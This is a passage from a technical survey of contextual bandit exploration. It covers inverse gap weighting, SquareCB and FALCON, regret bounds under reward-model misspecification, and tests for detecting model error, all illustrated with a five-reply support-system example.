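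The bound holds for any predictions and any true rewards, and it weights the error by the probabilities that the system actually used. This is convenient because a regression learns only from the actions that the system drew, and can be badly wrong about the rest. The bound can use this weighting because the gap cancels. An action has a small probability only if its gap is large, and such an action can be the best one only if the model is wrong about A, about that action, or about both by enough to make up the gap. Suppose the model is right about A. For D to be better, the prediction for D must be off by more than 0.20, which adds at least 0.04 · 0.20² = 0.0016 to the weighted squared error. If E is better than A, the error for E adds at least 0.0036, even though E has a smaller probability than D.

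A greedy rule has no such protection. In the earlier case where D's true rate is 0.60 and the other predictions are correct, the greedy rule draws only A, so its weighted error is zero even though it loses 0.10 in every round. Under inverse gap weighting with γ = 100, the weighted error is 0.04 · 0.30² = 0.0036. The bound multiplies this error by γ/4 and comes to 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. The actual regret of the round is 0.114, slightly more than the greedy rule's loss, but the system now collects about 4,000 draws of D that will correct the prediction.

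The argument fails for softmax at the step where the gap cancels, because 1/p grows exponentially with the gap. At τ = 0.05, 1/p is about 5,400 for E, but the subtraction can offset only γ · gap, which is 40. Clipping at 0.02 caps 1/p at 50. Under inverse gap weighting, 1/p grows linearly with the gap, at the fastest rate the subtraction can offset, so the rule explores about as little as the argument allows.

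Foster and colleagues found a slightly better version in their paper on model error. It applies one formula, 1/(λ + γ · gap), to every action including the favourite, and chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. They proved that this rule minimises the worst-case value of regret minus γ/4 times the squared error, and that the simpler form only approximates this rule. For the support system at γ = 100, λ is 1.73, and the probabilities are 0.577, 0.268, 0.085, 0.046 and 0.024. Tied actions get equal probabilities, and the expected loss rises to 0.033 per round. The rule requires a small numerical search for λ in every round.

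### Adding a fixed floor

At γ = 100 the support system meets its required minimum probability for B, C and D, but E gets 0.022 and needs 0.024. Lowering γ to 90 would fix this for the current predictions but would not guarantee it for later ones, because the guaranteed floor at γ = 90 is only 1/95, or 0.0105.

The designer can instead raise any probability that falls below its minimum and take the difference from the favourite. As long as no minimum exceeds 1/K, the favourite keeps at least 1/K. The step about the true best action still holds, since raising a probability only lowers 1/p. The loss from exploring grows by at most the sum, over the raised actions, of each action's minimum times its gap. Here only E is raised, and the extra loss is 0.0018 · 0.40 = 0.0007 per round, or about 70 solved problems over the whole run.

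### Choosing γ for a whole run

Summed over T rounds, the bound with γ/4 becomes

total expected regret ≤ 2KT/γ + (γ/4) · S

where S is the total squared prediction error over the run. The two terms are equal at γ = √(8KT/S), which gives a regret of at most √(2KTS). Foster and Rakhlin note that some regression methods keep S to the order of the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, if the true function is among them. Regret then grows with the square root of T. The same formula says what γ = 100 implies. It is the right choice for five actions if the average squared error is 0.004, meaning that predictions are typically wrong by about 0.06.

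Foster and Rakhlin's 2023 monograph gives a regret bound of √(2KTS/ε) + εT for ε-greedy. With the best ε, this bound grows as T^(2/3), faster than the √T growth for inverse gap weighting. With K = 5, T = 100,000 and S = 10, the bound is about 18,900 for ε-greedy and about 3,200 for inverse gap weighting. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the difference to ε-greedy exploring every action with the same probability, including clearly bad ones. Both figures are for the worst case, and either rule may do far better in practice.

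But the figure of 3,200 comes from setting γ to 632, which guarantees a floor of 1/637, or 0.0016. The support system needs a floor three times as high, 0.0048, to compare a thousand policies. A designer who tunes γ for regret alone will therefore usually need a separate floor.

### From Abe and Long to batch regression

The rule became popular only recently, but Abe and Long introduced it in 1999, in *Associative Reinforcement Learning Using Linear Probabilistic Concepts*, for rewards that are linear in the features. Foster and Rakhlin say that this paper contains essentially the first formulation of the contextual bandit problem, and that researchers who later worked on linear models largely forgot its techniques. Foster and Rakhlin saw that the argument never uses linearity, so the rule works with any regression method whose total squared error stays small.

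They called the algorithm SquareCB. In each round it asks the regression method for a prediction for every action, draws an action by inverse gap weighting, and updates the regression with the observed reward. They proved that no sampling rule can reduce the term 2K/γ below (1 − 1/K)/γ, so the dependence on γ cannot improve, though the two bounds still differ by a factor of about 2K. SquareCB is now included in Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning library that powered Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and in Meta's Pearl library.

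SquareCB has two requirements that many systems can't meet. Each reward must arrive before the next round, and the regression method must have a guarantee that holds even though its own past predictions influenced which actions the system drew. Efficient methods of this kind are known only for particular classes of models. Batch regression, which fits a model to a fixed dataset, is available for far more classes, but its guarantees assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution.

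Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, met this condition by dividing the run into epochs. Their algorithm, FALCON, does the following:

1. At the start of an epoch, it fits a reward model to past data by ordinary least squares. A more general version uses only the data from the epoch just ended.
2. It sets γ in proportion to the square root of K times the number of rounds so far, divided by a logarithmic term.
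3. It keeps the model and γ fixed until the epoch ends, and draws every action by inverse gap weighting.

Within an epoch the kernel doesn't change, so if contexts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the records are independent too. Rewards can arrive at any time before the next fit. If each epoch ends at twice the round number of the previous one, a run of 100,000 rounds needs 17 epochs. If the designer knows the number of rounds T in advance, a more aggressive schedule needs five, ending at rounds 632, 11,246, 47,427, 97,393 and 100,000, and the regret bound grows only by a doubly logarithmic factor. Using epochs also simplifies the log, since an epoch's model and γ are enough to recompute every propensity in it.

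The proof is harder than for SquareCB because the regression bounds the prediction error under the previous epoch's kernel, which produced the data, while the regret inequality requires a bound under the current kernel. Simchi-Levi and Xu close this gap by induction over the epochs, and the induction requires γ to rise gradually. Intuitively, the bound on the cover means that a policy that looked nearly best in the previous epoch had a small cover then, so the data is informative about its actions and the new model's predictions for them are fairly accurate on average. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, connect the two kinds of proof by showing that any kernel that meets their criterion for batch regression also meets the round-by-round criterion, up to small terms. They also extend the epoch method to large action sets.

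The constants in FALCON's theorem are very cautious. For 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, they give a γ of about 5 in the support system's last epoch. The system would then choose A with a probability of only 0.31 and lose 0.11 per round, so in practice designers tune γ. Because γ rises with the square root of the number of rounds, the floor 1/(K + γ) falls throughout the run, and the later rounds have the largest weights unless a fixed floor stops the decline.

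### Results on classification datasets

Large comparisons of exploration rules mostly use classification data. The system sees an example, picks a label, and learns only whether that label was right. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared rules this way on more than 500 datasets. RegCB, an optimistic rule that takes the action with the highest reward still plausible given the data, did best overall. The plain greedy rule also did well on many datasets.

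Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, repeated a simplified version on 516 of the datasets and added SquareCB. They also added their own AdaCB, which applies inverse gap weighting only to actions that the data has not yet ruled out. For each pair of rules, they counted the datasets on which one was significantly better and subtracted those on which it was significantly worse. The comparison also included Online Cover, a heuristic version of an older rule designed around classification instead of reward prediction. SquareCB's results against five of the other rules were as follows:

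| SquareCB against | All 516 datasets | Datasets with three or more actions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +86 | +55 |
| ε-greedy | +69 | +45 |
| RegCB | −71 | −5 |
| Online Cover | −52 | +8 |
| AdaCB | −44 | −23 |

About 400 of the datasets have only two actions, so the second column covers only the remaining hundred or so, and a lead of 45 or 55 datasets there is large. ε-greedy barely improved on the greedy rule, with a net lead of 4 datasets out of 516. In the 2026 tests of OrcaRouter, however, uniform mixing ended with a slightly better routing policy than an uncertainty bonus did.

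The comparison overstates how well every rule would perform in a live system, because Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset after seeing the results, and a live system gets only one attempt. They chose from 12 combinations of settings for SquareCB and 36 for AdaCB.

For a designer who wants a usable log, it matters more that the scoring counted only the mistakes made during the run. Of the three rules that beat SquareCB on the full collection, RegCB and AdaCB give some actions a probability of zero. RegCB always takes its chosen action, and AdaCB drops the actions it has ruled out. SquareCB's own settings let γ grow as high as 1,000 times the square root of the round number. With five actions and 100,000 rounds, that makes the floor about 0.000003 at the end of the run, and even the most cautious setting has a floor of only 0.0055.

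RegCB also has a known weakness. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph describes a problem with two actions, where the first always gives a reward of 1/2 and the second always gives 0. For each context, the candidate reward functions include one in which the second action gives a reward of 1 in that context alone. An optimistic rule tries the second action the first time it meets each context, because its observations in other contexts don't rule out a reward of 1. With a thousand contexts it loses 500 in reward, while the regret bound for inverse gap weighting grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

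## What an error in the reward model costs, and how coverage limits it

The regret bound for inverse gap weighting depends on S, the total squared prediction error over the run. Model error adds to S in every round, and the regret it causes depends on where the errors are and how often the system draws the affected actions.

### Three measures of model error

Besides u, the largest error anywhere, two other measures average the error. Foster and colleagues take the largest error among the actions in each context, square it, and average over the contexts that arrive. The other measure also averages over actions, weighting each by the probability that the system draws it.

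Suppose that the best candidate function predicts D's success rate 0.25 too low for 1% of users and makes no other errors. Then u is 0.25. The average squared error over contexts is 0.01 · 0.25² = 0.000625, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.025. If the sampling rule draws D with probability 0.04 for those users, the average squared error under the rule is only 0.000025, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.005. So a small u implies a small average over contexts, which implies a small average under any sampling rule, but neither implication holds in reverse.

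The average under a sampling rule leaves out any action that the rule never draws. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) therefore defines B as the largest such average over all the sampling rules that the reward model could generate, using the best candidate function for each rule. In the example, one of these rules always draws D, which raises B to 0.000625 unless another candidate predicts D better.

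### From average error to the value of a policy

A designer wants to know how far the model can misjudge a policy π, but a regression limits the model's error only on average over the actions that the system drew. The model's error for action a in context x is e(x,a) = f̂(x,a) − f(x,a), so its error in valuing π is the average of e(x,π(x)) over contexts.

**Change of measure.** The error at the policy's action equals a weighted average over the sampling rule:

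e(x,π(x)) = Σₐ p(a|x) · w(x,a) · e(x,a), where w(x,a) = 1{a = π(x)} / p(a|x)

Only the policy's own action contributes to the sum, and its probability cancels, as it does in the inverse propensity estimate.

**Cauchy–Schwarz.** This inequality limits the average of a product:

|average of w · e| ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average of e²)

All averages here are over contexts and over actions drawn from the sampling rule. The average of w² is the average over contexts of p(π(x)|x) · 1/p(π(x)|x)², which is the cover V(p,π). Hence

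|model's value for π − R(π)| ≤ √( V(p,π) × average squared error under p )

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove this inequality in *Proportional Response* and build their algorithm on it.

Suppose that in the support system the model predicts a success rate of 0.30 for D, the true rate is 0.55, and the other predictions are correct. Inverse gap weighting at γ = 100 draws D with probability 0.04, so the average squared error is 0.04 · 0.25² = 0.0025, a typical error of only 0.05. But the cover of "always D" is 1/0.04 = 25, so the bound on the error in that policy's estimated value is √(25 · 0.0025) = 0.25, which equals the true error. The bound is exact here because the model is wrong only about D, the one action the policy chooses. If the model were also wrong about A by 0.03, the bound would rise to 0.28, while the error in valuing D would still be 0.25.

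The bound loosens quickly as D becomes rarer. The third column below gives the largest possible error in the prediction for D when the average squared error is 0.0025. The last column gives the average squared error that results from an error of 0.25 on D.

| Probability of D | Cover of "always D" | Largest error on D if the average squared error is 0.0025 | Average squared error if D is off by 0.25 |
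|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.0125 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.0006 |
| 0.0048 | 208 | 0.72 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0025 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

At a probability of 0.0025 the bound reaches 1, so it does not restrict a success rate. A good overall fit is weak evidence about a rare action because the same mistake about D adds less to the average as D becomes rarer, as the last column shows.

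Under inverse gap weighting, a policy with a predicted gap of g has a cover of at most K + γg, so larger errors are possible only for policies that the model ranks further behind. At γ = 100, the error can be up to √((5 + 100g) · 0.0025). The policy's true value can exceed the model's prediction for the favourite by at most this error minus g. This excess is greatest at g = 0.0125, where it is 0.1125. D has a gap of 0.20 and an error of 0.25, so its excess is 0.05.

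### The price per round with K actions

The bound √(2KTS) on total regret already contains the price of model error. If some candidate function is within u of the truth everywhere, model error adds at most u² per round to S. Splitting the square root gives

total regret ≤ √(2KT · (noise part of S)) + √(2K) · u · T

Model error adds a term of order u√K to the regret per round. Foster and Rakhlin proved a bound of this kind for a γ chosen based on u. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey replaced u with the smaller √B, which reduces the added term to order √(KB).

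A simple case shows why K, the number of possible replies, appears. Suppose there are five replies, and each solves a user's problem with probability 0.40, except that for each user one reply, equally likely to be any of the five, succeeds with probability 0.50. The context contains a clue to which one it is, but the model's features leave the clue out. The model's best prediction is then 0.42 for every reply. This is 0.08 too low for one reply in five and 0.02 too high for the rest, so the average squared error is 0.0016 and the typical error is its square root, 0.04. Any sampling rule that uses the context only through this model has an average success rate of 0.42, while always choosing the best reply would give 0.50. The loss is 0.08 per round, which is √(K − 1) = 2 times the typical error. With 101 replies, the same calculation gives a factor of 10.

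No choice of γ or floor helps here. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey prove a lower bound of the same form for any K ≥ 2 and any B up to 1/(2K): for some problems, every rule that depends on the context only through the reward model loses at least a constant times √(KB) per round. Their result covers greedy rules, uniform mixing and inverse gap weighting, but not methods that search a list of policies directly without fitting rewards. Foster and colleagues note, however, that those methods guarantee low regret only against the best policy on the list.

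### Why the loss never averages out

Unlike noise, model error doesn't shrink as data arrives, so it adds to regret in every round. With K = 5, T = 100,000 and a noise part of S equal to 10, the regret bound is about 3,200. If model error adds 0.0025 to S per round, as the wrong prediction for D does, S rises by 250 and the bound becomes 16,100. In a run four times as long, the bound without model error doubles to 6,300, while the bound with it almost quadruples to 63,600. These are worst-case figures. In the example, the system loses about 0.066 per round, or 6,600 over 100,000 rounds, if its prediction for D never changes.

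Small model errors matter much less in a run of ordinary length. A typical error of 0.01 adds 10 to S over 100,000 rounds, which raises the bound from 3,200 to 4,500.

Regret per round can rise late in a run. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey simulated FALCON, the epoch algorithm of Simchi-Levi and Xu, on a problem with two actions and a context drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first action has a mean reward of 1 when the context is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the second always gives 0.5. The algorithm fitted straight lines, which can't represent the jump in the first action's reward. Averaged over 50 simulations, regret per round fell at first and then rose, and single runs swung between very good and very bad epochs.

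The swings come from the data the algorithm collects. In a good epoch, it takes the first action almost only when the context is above 0.5. Nearly all the rewards it records for that action are then 1, so the next fit overrates the action at low contexts and the algorithm makes many mistakes. Those mistakes supply the missing data at low contexts, the fit improves, and the cycle starts again. Guo and Xu describe a related failure in LinUCB, a common rule that adds an uncertainty bonus to linear predictions. If the model is wrong, LinUCB's policy may never settle, and confidence intervals computed after the run can then be invalid.

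### When least squares picks the wrong approximation

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even when a model class contains a function close to the truth everywhere, ordinary least squares may choose a different one, even with unlimited data. Such a class is therefore not necessarily safe, although the bounds in terms of u suggest that it is.

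Suppose the support system has two candidate functions. The first is off by 0.05 on every reply. The second is exact on A, B, C and E but predicts 0.30 for D, where the true value is 0.55. If D has probability 0.04, both have an average squared error of 0.0025. If γ rises from 100 to 110, D's probability falls to 0.037, the second function's error falls to 0.0023, and least squares selects it. The chosen model is then off by 0.25 on D, although the first function is off by only 0.05 on every reply. With a minimum probability above 0.04 for D, least squares would select the first function instead.

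Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. The squared error can grow by a factor as large as the highest ratio of a case's frequency in use to its frequency in the data. For "always D", that ratio is 25. Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares each pair of candidates only on the cases where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least 3u. Here the threshold is 0.15, and the two functions differ by that much only on D, where the first clearly fits better. The squared error is then of order u², whatever the ratio. But the remedy needs a candidate that is close to the truth everywhere. If the best candidate is close only on average, no method that returns one of the candidates can avoid the amplification.

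### Linear models: √d in place of √K

If a news site has 10,000 articles, an added regret of u√K comes to 100u per round. Linear models can do better because they describe each action by d features and predict its reward as a weighted sum of them, so results on one article also inform the predictions for others.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study this case without contexts. Suppose that the system draws action a, written as its vector of features, with probability ρ(a), and fits the weights by least squares. Let G be the sum of ρ(a) · a aᵀ over all actions. Without noise, the prediction for an action b then differs from the best linear prediction by at most

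u · √(bᵀG⁻¹b)

The quantity under the root, bᵀG⁻¹b, corresponds to 1/p. If every action has its own feature, G is diagonal and the quantity is exactly 1/ρ(b). Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of ρ keeps it at or below d for all actions at once. With that ρ, the error is at most u√d + u, where the second term is the amount by which the best linear prediction itself may be wrong.

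Over n rounds with k actions, the regret of their algorithm is at most a constant times

√(dn · log(nk)) + u · n · √d · log n

and the last logarithm disappears if the designer knows u. They also prove a lower bound: for some sets of features, every algorithm has a regret of at least

u · min(n, (k − 1)/2) · √((d − 1)/(8 log k))

on some reward function. When the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds, the two bounds agree up to logarithms, and the loss of order u√d per round is unavoidable in the worst case. For the 10,000 articles with 100 features, it is about 10u.

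The loss from an error in the reward model depends on how the system collects its data. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with contexts in which LinUCB loses 0.5 per round in the second half of a long run, even when the model error is arbitrarily small. In the first half, each round offers a single action whose features are about as small as the model error, and the error reverses the sign of both learned weights. In the second half, each round offers an action with large features and a true reward of 0.5, and an alternative with a reward of 0. LinUCB confidently predicts −0.5 for the better action, so it always takes the alternative. The early rounds covered the better action so poorly that bᵀG⁻¹b was enormous.

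### Is a nearly right model enough?

The √d results were a response to *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which considered systems that make H decisions in a row. It showed that finding a nearly best policy can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with H, even when a linear function of the features can predict the value of every policy to within an error of order √(H/d) and the system knows exactly how actions change the situation.

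The argument uses a problem in which one of k actions has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. Each action gets a random feature vector of length 1. In enough dimensions, these vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so using the rewarded action's own vector as the weights predicts 1 for that action and nearly 0 for every other. A good linear model therefore exists whichever action is rewarded. But the features are fixed before the rewarded action is chosen, so they give no information about which one it is, and the system has to try half of the actions on average. For a million actions and an error of 0.1, the construction needs about 11,000 features.

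Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied that whether learning can be efficient depends on the size of u√d. In the haystack it is at least √(8 ln k), which is about 10 for a million actions and far larger than any difference in reward. When u√d is small, at most 0.01 in their simplified condition, a system can find an action within 0.25 of the best in a number of trials that depends on d and u but not on k. If a model with few features has a small error, those features must carry real information about rewards, but a model with many features can reach the same error by accident.

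Lattimore and colleagues treated this as a trade-off between accuracy and the number of trials. With d = 400 and a suitably bad set of features, finding an action within 2u of the best takes at least 130,000 trials. Finding one within about 59u takes at most 2,900, however many actions there are. In their view, the answer depends on whether the designer accepts an error √d times larger than the model's own. Du and colleagues, in a later version of their paper, accept that the replies show their threshold depends on u and d in the right way. They also argue that hard cases are common, since almost all feature extractors admit one. This is more worrying for features chosen without regard to rewards than for features learned from them.

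In ordinary prediction, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error of a linear fit is of order d/n + u², so d doesn't multiply the model error. Model error does more harm in a bandit system because the system chooses the action with the highest prediction, and the model often overestimates that action's reward.

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) removes the extra factor for some kernel models, which predict an action's reward from similar actions, and reduces the regret from model error to about u per round. This requires that an error in one region of the action space has little effect on predictions elsewhere. In general, some regret of order u per round remains.

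*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) avoids even that loss by assuming that the model's error at each action is at most a fixed fraction of how much worse that action is than the best one. Regret per round then goes to zero. The assumption fails in the support system because the model is wrong about D, the best reply.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) adds a penalty to the objective for deviating from a reference policy. The best policy then shifts smoothly when predictions change, so small errors have only a second-order effect, and the model-error term grows with T · u². At u = 0.05, that is 0.0025 per round, before constants. This improvement applies only to regret that includes the penalty, and the guarantee assumes that the designer knows u.

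## Acting when the size of the model error is unknown

A designer who knows the size of the model error can set γ to suit it. For the support system, the best γ is 632 if the model can represent the truth. If the model's predictions are typically off by 0.05 however much data arrives, the total squared error S rises from 10 to 260 and the best γ falls to 124. Using 632 in the second case raises the regret bound from 16,100 to 42,700, and using 124 in the first raises it from 3,200 to 8,400.

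### Why the error can't be measured or guessed

A poor fit between predictions and rewards can come from noise alone, so it is not a reliable measure of model error. Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.50 for reply A for every user. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the squared difference between prediction and reward is exactly 0.25 in every round. This holds whether every user has a 50% chance of success, which makes the model perfect, or half of the users have a 90% chance and the other half 10%, which makes the model wrong by 0.40 for every user. The squared error of this model stays at 0.25 however much data is collected, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

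Algorithm designers often handle an unknown constant by doubling. They start with a small guess, run the algorithm until the data are inconsistent with it, then double the guess and continue. Foster and colleagues explain that doubling is hard to apply to the size of the model error, because recognising a wrong guess seems to require the true average rewards. Regret can't be used to detect a wrong guess either, since it depends on what the best action would have earned.

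The log records how much reward the system collected under different settings, and it gives an unbiased estimate of any policy's average reward, whatever the model predicts. Each of the following methods uses one or both of these.

### Running several copies under a master

Foster and colleagues run about ln T copies of the same algorithm, each tuned to a different model error. For 100,000 rounds that makes 11 copies, tuned to errors of 0.37, 0.14, 0.05, 0.018 and so on, each smaller than the last by a factor of e. Unless the true error is negligible, one copy's setting is within a factor of e of it. A second algorithm, the master, chooses among the copies. In each round:

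1. The master draws copy m with probability q(m).
2. That copy computes its sampling rule for the current context and draws the action.
3. The copy updates its reward model with the result, and the master updates its probabilities.

The master is a bandit algorithm that chooses among copies instead of actions. Its problem is harder than an ordinary bandit problem because a copy performs better as it gets more rounds. The master may give few rounds to a good copy that starts badly, so the copy learns little and continues to perform badly.

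To account for this, the analysis weights each of a copy's rounds by 1/q(m), just as the inverse propensity estimate weights rewards. The total regret then splits into two parts:

total regret = master's shortfall against always using copy m + weighted regret of copy m

Let ρ be the largest weight that copy m has had so far. If m is the well-tuned copy, its weighted regret is at most of order

√ρ · √(KT · noise part of S) + ε√K · T

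where ε is the root-mean-square model error. If the master's probability for this copy ever falls to 0.01, ρ is 100 and the noise term is ten times as large. Foster and colleagues therefore use a master whose own regret bound contains a negative term proportional to √ρ, scaled to cancel the noise term. The model-error term doesn't contain ρ, so the designer can set the scale without knowing ε. In general, combining algorithms in this way requires knowing the best attainable regret in advance, and the paper presents model error as an exception.

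The final regret bound is of order

√(KT · ln T · noise part of S) + ε√K · T

This bound is the same as the one for a known error, except for an extra factor of √(ln T) in the noise term, which is about 3.4 for 100,000 rounds. It holds for contexts that arrive in any order fixed in advance, so the mix of users can drift as long as the true reward function stays the same.

Each round takes little computation because only the chosen copy makes a prediction and learns. The larger drawback is that each record trains only one of the 11 copies. To compensate, each copy lowers its γ as its ρ grows. In the support system, if the master starts with equal probabilities, γ is already capped at 67 in the first round. The eight copies tuned to the smallest errors all start at that cap, so at first the system has only four distinct values of γ.

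A designer can log either the probability that the chosen copy gave the action or the average of that probability over all copies, weighted by q. Both give unbiased estimates, but the average avoids the largest weights. Suppose that two copies are equally likely and draw D with probabilities 0.002 and 0.10. The cover of "always D" is then about 20 with the average probability, 0.051, and 255 with the chosen copy's probability. However, computing the average requires a prediction from every copy in every round.

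The master compares copies only by reward, so it can favour one that logs less evidence about the best reply. In the earlier case, the model predicts 0.30 for D instead of 0.55. If no copy can correct this, the copy tuned to an error of 0.37 (γ = 6) draws D 16% of the time, but it also draws E often and solves only 43% of problems. A copy with γ = 67 draws D 5% of the time and solves 48%. The master will shift towards the second copy, although the first collects about three times as much evidence about D, the best reply.

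### Testing for a drop in reward

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey avoid running copies. Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, is the epoch algorithm FALCON with a switch that starts in the "safe" position. At the end of each epoch it computes a lower confidence bound on the average reward of that epoch's kernel, and it keeps the highest such bound, l. The best policy must earn at least l per round. If noise still outweighs model error, theory also limits how far the system can fall short of the best policy. The total reward after t rounds should therefore satisfy

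total reward ≥ t · l − allowance for chance − regret expected with a correct model

The algorithm checks this condition 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds into each epoch and again at the epoch's end. If the condition fails, the algorithm permanently sets the switch to "not safe" and returns to the past kernel with the highest lower bound. Its regret from model error matches the √(KB) lower bound up to a constant, and it avoids the master's factor of √(ln T).

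The method was tested on the problem where FALCON, fitting straight lines to a reward with a jump, became worse in later epochs. A second check, on each epoch's average reward, was added. The algorithm detected the problem some time after the twelfth epoch, about 4,000 rounds into the run, and from then on regret per round stayed level instead of rising.

This kind of test detects only errors that make the reward fall. In the support system with the wrong prediction for D, uniform sampling would solve 41% of problems, inverse gap weighting at γ = 100 solves 48%, and the share approaches 50% as γ grows. The reward never drops, so the test never detects the error, even though always offering D would solve 55%.

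### Comparing the model with the log

Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the reward check with a direct comparison in *Proportional Response*. After each epoch, the algorithm splits the data into three equal parts. It fits a new reward model to the first part and uses the second to construct the next kernel. On the third, it values every policy π in the class twice. M(π) is the average of the model's predictions for the actions that π would choose, and R̂(π) is the inverse propensity estimate. The model passes if, for every policy and for the new kernel as well,

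|M(π) − R̂(π)| ≤ 2.05√(αξ) + 1.1√ξ + √(αξ) · Σⱼ Gⱼ(π) / (40j² √(αⱼ₋₁ξⱼ))

Here ξ is the noise rate for the epoch, and α, which starts at 3K, is the algorithm's running upper bound on the optimal cover. Gⱼ(π) is how far π falls short of the best policy under the model used in epoch j, as estimated with that model.

The noise allowance includes 2√(αξ) because, while noise dominates, the model's value for a well-covered policy and the inverse propensity estimate can each be off by √(αξ). The extra 0.05 allows for the largest single weight. Averaging predictions over a finite sample of contexts can add an error of √ξ, and estimating the gaps Gⱼ adds a further 0.1√ξ.

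Policies that earlier models ranked far behind the favourite had a larger cover, so both of their estimates are less reliable. The sum widens the tolerance for these policies in proportion to their gaps. It uses gaps instead of measured covers partly because gaps are simple averages over contexts. This lets a standard classification solver find the policy with the worst disagreement in two calls, one for overestimates and one for underestimates, without listing every policy.

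The analysis defines a safe epoch m*, the last epoch m for which

ξₘ₊₁ ≥ 2B

where ξₘ₊₁ is the noise rate for the model fitted to epoch m. Up to this point, the model's average squared error is at most ξₘ₊₁, as if noise were the only problem. The algorithm doesn't know B, so it can't compute m*. But the authors prove that, with high probability, the test never fails at or before m*. A failure is therefore evidence that model error has overtaken noise. If the test still passes after m*, the model's values remain accurate enough for the next kernel to keep its guarantees, whatever B is.

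With ξ(n) = 11.3/n, as for a thousand policies, we can estimate roughly when this happens. The noise rate of a third of an epoch is then about 34 divided by the epoch's length, and the algorithm uses twice that. If the typical error is 0.05, so that B = 0.0025, noise outweighs model error in epochs of up to about 13,600 rounds. If the typical error is 0.01, it does so in epochs of up to about 339,000 rounds, so in a run of 100,000 the test should never fail, and an error that small does little harm.

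### A simplified test on reply D

In practice, a designer can replace the theoretical allowance with a multiple of the standard error. Suppose the support system draws D with probability 0.04 for 100,000 rounds. The inverse propensity estimate for "always D" then comes out near 0.55, with a standard error of

√((0.55/0.04 − 0.55²)/100,000) = 0.012

The model predicts 0.30. The difference of 0.25 is about 21 standard errors, far too large to be chance.

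The system doesn't need to wait that long. A tolerance of four standard errors gives a false alarm about once in 16,000 comparisons, which is adequate for five policies and 17 epochs. With that tolerance, an epoch of about 3,500 rounds is long enough to detect the error in D. With a thousand policies there are 17,000 comparisons, so five standard errors would be safer.

The test is much less sensitive with the theoretical constants. After an epoch of 32,768 rounds with α = 15, the first two terms of the tolerance come to 0.41, and the allowance for D's gap of 0.20 adds less than 0.01. The test would therefore miss the error of 0.25, which would take an epoch of about 95,000 rounds to detect. The reward test is looser still. In an epoch that follows one of 32,768 rounds, it allows a regret of 0.84 per round, so a system that solves half of its problems could not fail it.

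### What freezing does

When the policy-value test fails, the algorithm stops updating the kernel and uses the current one for the rest of the run. Freezing the kernel limits the loss but doesn't repair the model. In the support system at γ = 100, the frozen kernel would keep losing 0.066 per round. If the system had continued to raise γ, it would have drawn A almost every time and lost only 0.05 per round.

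Freezing keeps D's probability at 0.04, whereas at γ = 632 it would fall to 0.0076, so the run collects more evidence about D. At the end of the run, the algorithm chooses a policy from the log, not from the model, and the logged data strongly support D. A designer watching the test could act sooner, because the comparison shows which policy the model misjudged. The designer could then switch to D or correct the model immediately. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey list continued experimentation after a failed test as an open direction.

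A permanent freeze is riskier when conditions change. Both tests assume that contexts and rewards come from one fixed distribution. If a faulty product release makes every problem harder, the reward test may count the drop in rewards as model error and freeze a kernel that was working well. The policy-value test is less vulnerable to this problem because the new model and the estimates come from the same epoch. But once that test has failed for any reason, the kernel can't adapt to a new mix of users.

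### Why the test needs a floor

The test can only be as accurate as its inverse propensity estimates. The table below gives the smallest error in the model's prediction for D that exceeds four standard errors, assuming a true rate of 0.55.

| Probability of D | Epoch of 4,096 rounds | 16,384 rounds | 65,536 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.0048 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | none | 0.73 | 0.37 |
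| 0.0001 | none | none | none |

"None" means that the required error exceeds 1, which is impossible for a success rate. At a probability of 0.0001, the model could predict anything for D and still pass. With a fixed tolerance instead, the model would fail the test because of noise in the estimate rather than error in the model. In an epoch of 4,096 rounds, D would usually not appear, so its estimate would be 0. If it appeared once and succeeded, the estimate would be 2.4.

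If a model wrongly ranks action D low, D is chosen rarely, which weakens the evidence against the model. A minimum probability for every action prevents this. In *Proportional Response*, the kernel itself guarantees a minimum of order √ξ, which shrinks slowly enough that the largest weight adds only the 0.05 in the tolerance.

A floor can't help with errors that cancel within every policy. In the earlier example where the model's features leave out the clue to each user's best reply, every policy built on those features earns the 0.42 that the model predicts. The test therefore passes at any sample size, even though the system loses 0.08 per round compared with a policy that could use the missing clue.

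### Moving to a richer model

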